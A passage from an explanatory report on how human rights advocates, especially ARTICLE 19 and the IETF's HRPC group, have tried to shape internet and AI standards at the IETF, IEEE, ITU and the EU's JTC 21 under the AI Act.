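Human rights reviews would be better evidence, because a reviewer can ask for a particular change. HRPC participants have a public repository for these reviews. Under the IRTF group's instructions, as of May 2024, a reviewer picks a draft, answers the questions in the guidelines, and sends the result to the draft's authors or working group. The suggested introduction describes the review as an individual contribution and expresses the hope that the authors and the IETF's leadership will consider it, but they have no duty to reply. The instructions don't ask reviewers to record whether a draft changed. To show that a review had an effect, someone would need to compare the draft before and after it and check the working group's discussion for other reasons for the change.

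The IETF took its best-known step in defence of privacy before HRPC could have influenced it. After Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013 that the US National Security Agency and its partners were conducting mass surveillance, the IETF responded with RFC 7258, which classed pervasive monitoring as an attack that protocol designers should try to counter. It published the document in May 2014, five months before Doria, ten Oever and Varon wrote their first proposal. The IETF's commitment to encryption therefore can't be credited to the guidelines, even though later encrypted protocols do much of what the guidelines' questions call for.

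RFC 7258 also shows that the engineers' non-prescriptiveness had limits. They did not want to dictate how people used networks, but they were willing to oppose pervasive monitoring. Cath-Speth argues that privacy and freedom from government surveillance fitted the liberal values many of them already held, so they took more responsibility for those issues than for social justice or other human rights. In her view, the advocates made things worse by copying the IETF's procedures and templates so closely that they took on its reluctance to discuss politics. One advocate told her that playing by the book "got us nowhere".

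Dislike of human rights language plausibly explains part of why engineers ignored RFC 8280, but it can't be the whole reason if engineers who care about privacy also mostly ignore optional privacy guidance. Cath-Speth reports that RFC 6973, the IETF privacy guidance that HRPC used as its template, isn't widely used either. Mueller and Badiei's explanation, that the advocates misunderstood how technology affects society, also doesn't account for the limited use of RFC 6973. A simpler possibility is that busy engineers rarely work through long lists of optional questions, whatever the subject.

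### HRPC in 2026

HRPC has since tried to change its remit. The IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (2023), a charter proposed in November 2023, would rename the group the Human Rights and Policy Considerations Research Group. The group would still suggest guidelines to engineers, but would also explain to policymakers and civil society how technical constraints limit their choices. A note states that "HRPC does not set policy for the IETF", which addresses the fear of prescription that Cath described. According to the IRTF, the proposal was still under review in August 2026, and the original charter remained in force.

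Most of the group's recent meeting time has gone to invited talks. The minutes in the IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations (hrpc) RG* (2025) show that in Madrid in July 2025, one speaker described that year's internet shutdown in Iran and another was Maria Farrell, who has written about the need to "rewild" the internet. The IRTF's *Agenda IETF126* (2026) lists three talks for the one-hour session in Vienna in July 2026, on network measurement, the influence of large cloud companies on internet governance (given by Cath), and the UN human rights office's proposals. These talks serve the group's aim of raising awareness, but none reviewed a protocol that engineers were still designing.

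HRPC is slow to finish its own documents. In Madrid, the chairs planned a last call for comments on a draft about intimate partner violence, which considers how technology design affects people whose abusers live with them or know them well. A year later, the IRTF's slides for the Vienna session, *HRPC @ IETF 126 Vienna*, still listed it as an active draft, along with one on freedom of association that needed revision.

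By August 2026, Mallory Knodel was the group's only listed chair. Sofia Celi, who was still co-chair in March, had joined Doria and ten Oever on the list of former chairs. ARTICLE 19's role in the group has shrunk since ten Oever, who was still on its staff when the first draft of the revised guidelines appeared in March 2018, left the organisation. At the Madrid session, ARTICLE 19's Chantal Joris spoke about the law that applies to technology in armed conflict.

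## What has ARTICLE 19 done on AI and surveillance standards at the IEEE, the ITU and in Europe?

ARTICLE 19 helped lead part of an IEEE project on the ethics of AI and publicly criticised surveillance standards that Chinese companies had proposed at the ITU. In Europe, where AI standards will have the most legal force, other organisations have done most of the documented work.

### Ethics at the IEEE

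ARTICLE 19's *Governance with teeth* (2019) says only that the organisation had made several submissions to the IEEE's initiative on AI ethics and co-chaired "several working groups of the initiative", which it does not name. One may have been the committee on methods for ethical research and design. The credits of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the initiative's main publication, list Corinne Cath, the co-author of RFC 8280, as the committee's co-chair with Raja Chatila. They give no affiliation for her, though she had earlier worked for ten Oever.

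The initiative's committees wrote chapters of guidance. Separate working groups write the 7000 series, the IEEE's standards on ethics in system design, and it isn't clear from ARTICLE 19's sentence whether its staff chaired any of those groups. The first of the book's eight general principles is that AI systems should respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights. A different committee, under Mark Halverson and Peet van Biljon, was responsible for the general principles. ARTICLE 19 would have wanted this one, but the credits don't show who proposed it.

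*Ethically Aligned Design* is also the kind of document ARTICLE 19 was criticising at the time. In *Governance with teeth*, it argued that ethical principles for AI usually lack precise wording, independent oversight, reporting requirements and penalties for violations. A company can therefore adopt principles and ignore them, leaving the people it harms with no one to complain to. ARTICLE 19 borrowed Ben Wagner's term "ethics washing" to describe firms' use of such principles to put off regulation.

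Its examples came mostly from large technology companies. Google published AI principles after its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to improve the targeting of US military drones, but did not disclose how much the principles affected its work. Facebook helped found the Partnership on AI, a group that develops good practice, but researchers found that Facebook's ad delivery system discriminated by race and gender. ARTICLE 19 was also a member of the Partnership.

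The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told software engineers to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, while they worked. The code had no "observed effect". The company examples show only that principles failed in particular cases, whereas this experiment tested whether reading a code changes what engineers do. HRPC's optional questions had similarly little effect at the IETF.

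ARTICLE 19 proposed basing ethics initiatives on human rights law, which identifies who has a right and who must respect it. It asked companies to assess how their systems affect human rights, keep auditing those systems and provide ways to get redress. It asked states to do the same for public-sector AI and to set up remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate.

But human rights law is harder to enforce against companies than the title of ARTICLE 19's paper suggests. The treaties bind states, and the UN principles on business and human rights, which ARTICLE 19 asked companies to affirm, are not binding. A company can endorse those principles and ignore them as easily as it can ignore an ethics code. Enforcement against companies depends on legislatures passing laws with specific duties and penalties. The EU later did this with its AI Act, but left much of the detail to standards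 bodies.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

The 2019 facial recognition proposal that ITIF later cited was one of several submitted to the ITU by Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom. Others covered video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* summarised the story, which the Financial Times first reported. The facial recognition draft required systems to store characteristics such as race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars in a database.

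That requirement would have put a policy choice inside a technical document. A camera system can match a face to a photograph without a separate entry for race. Adding that entry lets an operator search for everyone of a particular race. Manufacturers following the standard would have to build a database that allows this. Critics quoted in the report objected that the proposals went beyond technical specifications by setting out uses and data requirements. A source who worked closely with the ITU also said that a proposed standard for smart street lights closely mirrored a ZTE product.

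Mehwish Ansari of ARTICLE 19 criticised ITU standards meetings for having "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present". Ansari also argued that the field was not mature enough for anyone to set standards in it, which was a reason to stop the work altogether even if more experts attended.

ITIF's argument that countries can decline a bad standard is weakest where governments have few alternatives. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights online, said that African states tended to go along with proposals from China and the ITU because they lacked the resources to develop standards themselves. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy.

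The companies expected to finish the facial recognition draft by the end of 2019 and then put it through a fast-track approval process. Biometric Update's article predates any decision. In 2023 ITIF discussed the standard's adoption only as a hypothetical, which is weak evidence that the ITU had not adopted it in that form. The ITU could still have adopted a later version without the entry for race, and ITIF's discussion is not evidence that ARTICLE 19 stopped the draft.

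The UN human rights office's draft guidelines, which the ITU was discussing in 2026, could let people raise such problems before a standard is drafted. At that stage someone could have asked why a face database needed to record race at all, though an outside expert would still have needed a government to take up the question. UN bodies initiated this work. Ansari had described the problem years earlier, but that does not show that ARTICLE 19 prompted the work.

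### How the AI Act gives standards legal force

In the EU, a similar choice about what a system must do can acquire legal effect. The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in education, workplaces and courts, in general terms. Technical standards then fill in the detail, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards that cover particular requirements of the Act. It did this in May 2023 and amended the request in 2025.
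2. Experts in the working groups of JTC 21, the two bodies' joint committee on AI, write the drafts. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
3. The national standards bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment, and then vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
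5. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

The presumption makes following a standard the easiest way to comply, and most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. For most firms, the incentives are "impractical to ignore", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

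The EU has used this method since 1985, mainly for product safety. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice in AI. They have also pointed out that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as evidence of compliance with fundamental rights. Testing whether a provider has reduced the risk to people's rights to an "acceptable" level, as the Act requires, is much harder than testing whether a toy catches fire, because someone first has to decide what is acceptable.

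Members of JTC 21 disagreed over how to define "risk". Some wanted to use an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the quality management that the Act requires. That standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert on the committee told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies corporate lobbying, that the international definition would have let firms balance profit against human rights (*Bias baked in*, 2025). The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission eventually ruled the international standard unsuitable for this purpose.

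Standards on bias raise the same difficulty. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, James Davenport, a University of Bath academic who convenes one of JTC 21's working groups, outlined a draft standard for assessing bias in datasets, measuring it and reducing it. Beside the section on measures, he wrote "help welcomed". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every step of such a procedure and still sell a system that discriminates.

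ARTICLE 19's general objection that standards bodies are not neutral applies strongly here, but the detailed European criticism comes from others, including Corporate Europe Observatory and the consumer organisation BEUC. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls the European system "ill-equipped" for the risks that AI poses to consumers. The Commission named 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, but not ARTICLE 19, as examples of civil-society groups active in JTC 21. These were only examples, so ARTICLE 19 may also have been active, but the list is not evidence that it was.

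### Who sits on JTC 21?

Critics often say that companies and consultancies make up 55% of JTC 21, a figure from Corporate Europe Observatory. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, so the Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources. It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies. It also counted the members of some national committees, which matter because national standards bodies cast the votes.

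| Committee | Companies | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people found online) | 55% with consultancies, 38% without | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| French national committee | More than half | 18%, including other researchers | 4% |
| British national committee (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |

The investigators acknowledged that their JTC 21 list was incomplete, and the Commission told them more than 200 experts were involved. The investigators saw no reason to suspect bias in which experts reported their membership. That seems too confident, since some people have more professional reason than others to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

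The Commission, by contrast, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to a questionnaire launched in March 2025. A year earlier it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Much of the conflict may be due to how consultants are classified. If some of them count as independents, both figures could be roughly right, because corporations alone made up only 38% of the people found online. But consultants may have corporate clients, and those on the committee don't have to declare publicly who is paying them.

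Headcounts also don't show how a multinational can gain influence by joining the national standards body of each country where it has a branch and sending employees to several delegations. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, saw an expert from one country defend a comment by an expert from another when both worked for the same company. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a delegation head must present the position their national committee has agreed.

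Groups outside big business hold some important positions, which is the strongest evidence on the other side. The European Trade Union Confederation leads JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, and a representative of the consumer body ANEC now co-chairs it. ANEC also has experts in all the working groups. Small Business Standards convenes the group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. These three organisations and an environmental coalition receive EU money for their standards work. ANEC's operating grants, which cover all subjects, average €1.37 million a year. But none of the four has a vote, and small firms that sell AI may share large firms' interest in light requirements.

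The Commission also defends industry's large role on the grounds that companies know how the systems work and will be the main users of the standards, so a standard written without them might be impossible to apply. It rejected extending its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to standard-setting because they would exclude anyone working for an AI provider. The argument for industry's role is convincing for test methods, but expertise gives a company no special authority to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has suggested that the Commission write "common specifications" for rights concerns that the standards don't cover. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, though it might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

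### The Ombudsman and the timetable

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025 that the process was secretive and unbalanced. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The Commission replied that it did have to monitor their work and check the results, but could not interfere in the technical content.

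They also disagreed about releasing the committee's papers. In 2024 the Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In the European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extended to such papers.

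Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully and is working to involve civil society more (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later she published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She suggested that the Commission press the standards bodies for more openness, but did not order the release of JTC 21's minutes or membership list.

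The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them in 2025, but by February 2026 it had not published a reference to any harmonised standard for the AI Act and was considering guidance to fill the gap. By then JTC 21 had drawn up a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, though ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warned that the dates would keep changing. Biometric Update reports that the EU has also provisionally agreed to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

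Hurrying the standards also has drawbacks. Leaders of several of the AI standards have asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus-building process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*. Groups without a vote depend on that process most, because their influence comes from persuading other experts in the working groups. The rules that give these groups a place may also change, because the Commission has proposed replacing the regulation under which the four EU-funded organisations take part (Adach 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

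### Shaping a standard or opposing the technology

ARTICLE 19 has called for a ban or moratorium on some biometric technologies, which makes its work on standards awkward, because a committee writing a facial recognition standard normally assumes that people will use the technology. If an advocate persuades the committee to remove the entry for race, that prevents one kind of abuse, but the cameras can still identify everyone at a protest, and the manufacturer can now advertise that it follows an international standard.

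One argument for taking part is that companies will probably sell these systems anyway. If governments that can't write their own standards adopt the ITU's, removing a harmful requirement could protect people whom a campaign for a ban in Europe would not reach. Staying away also leaves the drafting to others, as happened after the IETF declined to write wiretapping standards in 2000. In *Governance with teeth*, ARTICLE 19 advised civil society to engage with ethics initiatives and press for strong human rights protections in them. The dispute over "risk" in JTC 21 suggests that objections made during drafting can matter, although the Commission's legal authority helped settle that dispute.

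Participation can, however, make a process look more legitimate without giving advocates much control over it. The Commission cited the involvement of consumer, union and rights groups when it defended JTC 21 to the Ombudsman, even though the four EU-funded groups cannot vote. The work also takes a lot of staff time. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to documents alone took nine months. Advocates might achieve more by spending that time on parliaments, which can ban a technology outright.

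Ansari's position in 2019 falls between the two. An organisation can attend a standards meeting to argue that the body should not write the standard, and the IETF's decision on wiretapping shows that a standards body can refuse. Refusing would be harder for JTC 21, which is carrying out a request under a law that already permits high-risk systems. Advocates there who want a ban have to seek it from legislators, and refusing to discuss the standard would not make the technology illegal in the meantime.

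Whether ARTICLE 19 should take part therefore depends partly on what it objects to. If the problem is a feature that engineers can remove, such as a database entry for race, the case for taking part is strong. But no technical standard can resolve an objection to identifying people in public at all, and a more accurate system may make that problem worse. ARTICLE 19 could still join the standards committee to try to limit the damage, but it would need to keep campaigning publicly for the ban so that companies and governments could not present its participation as approval.
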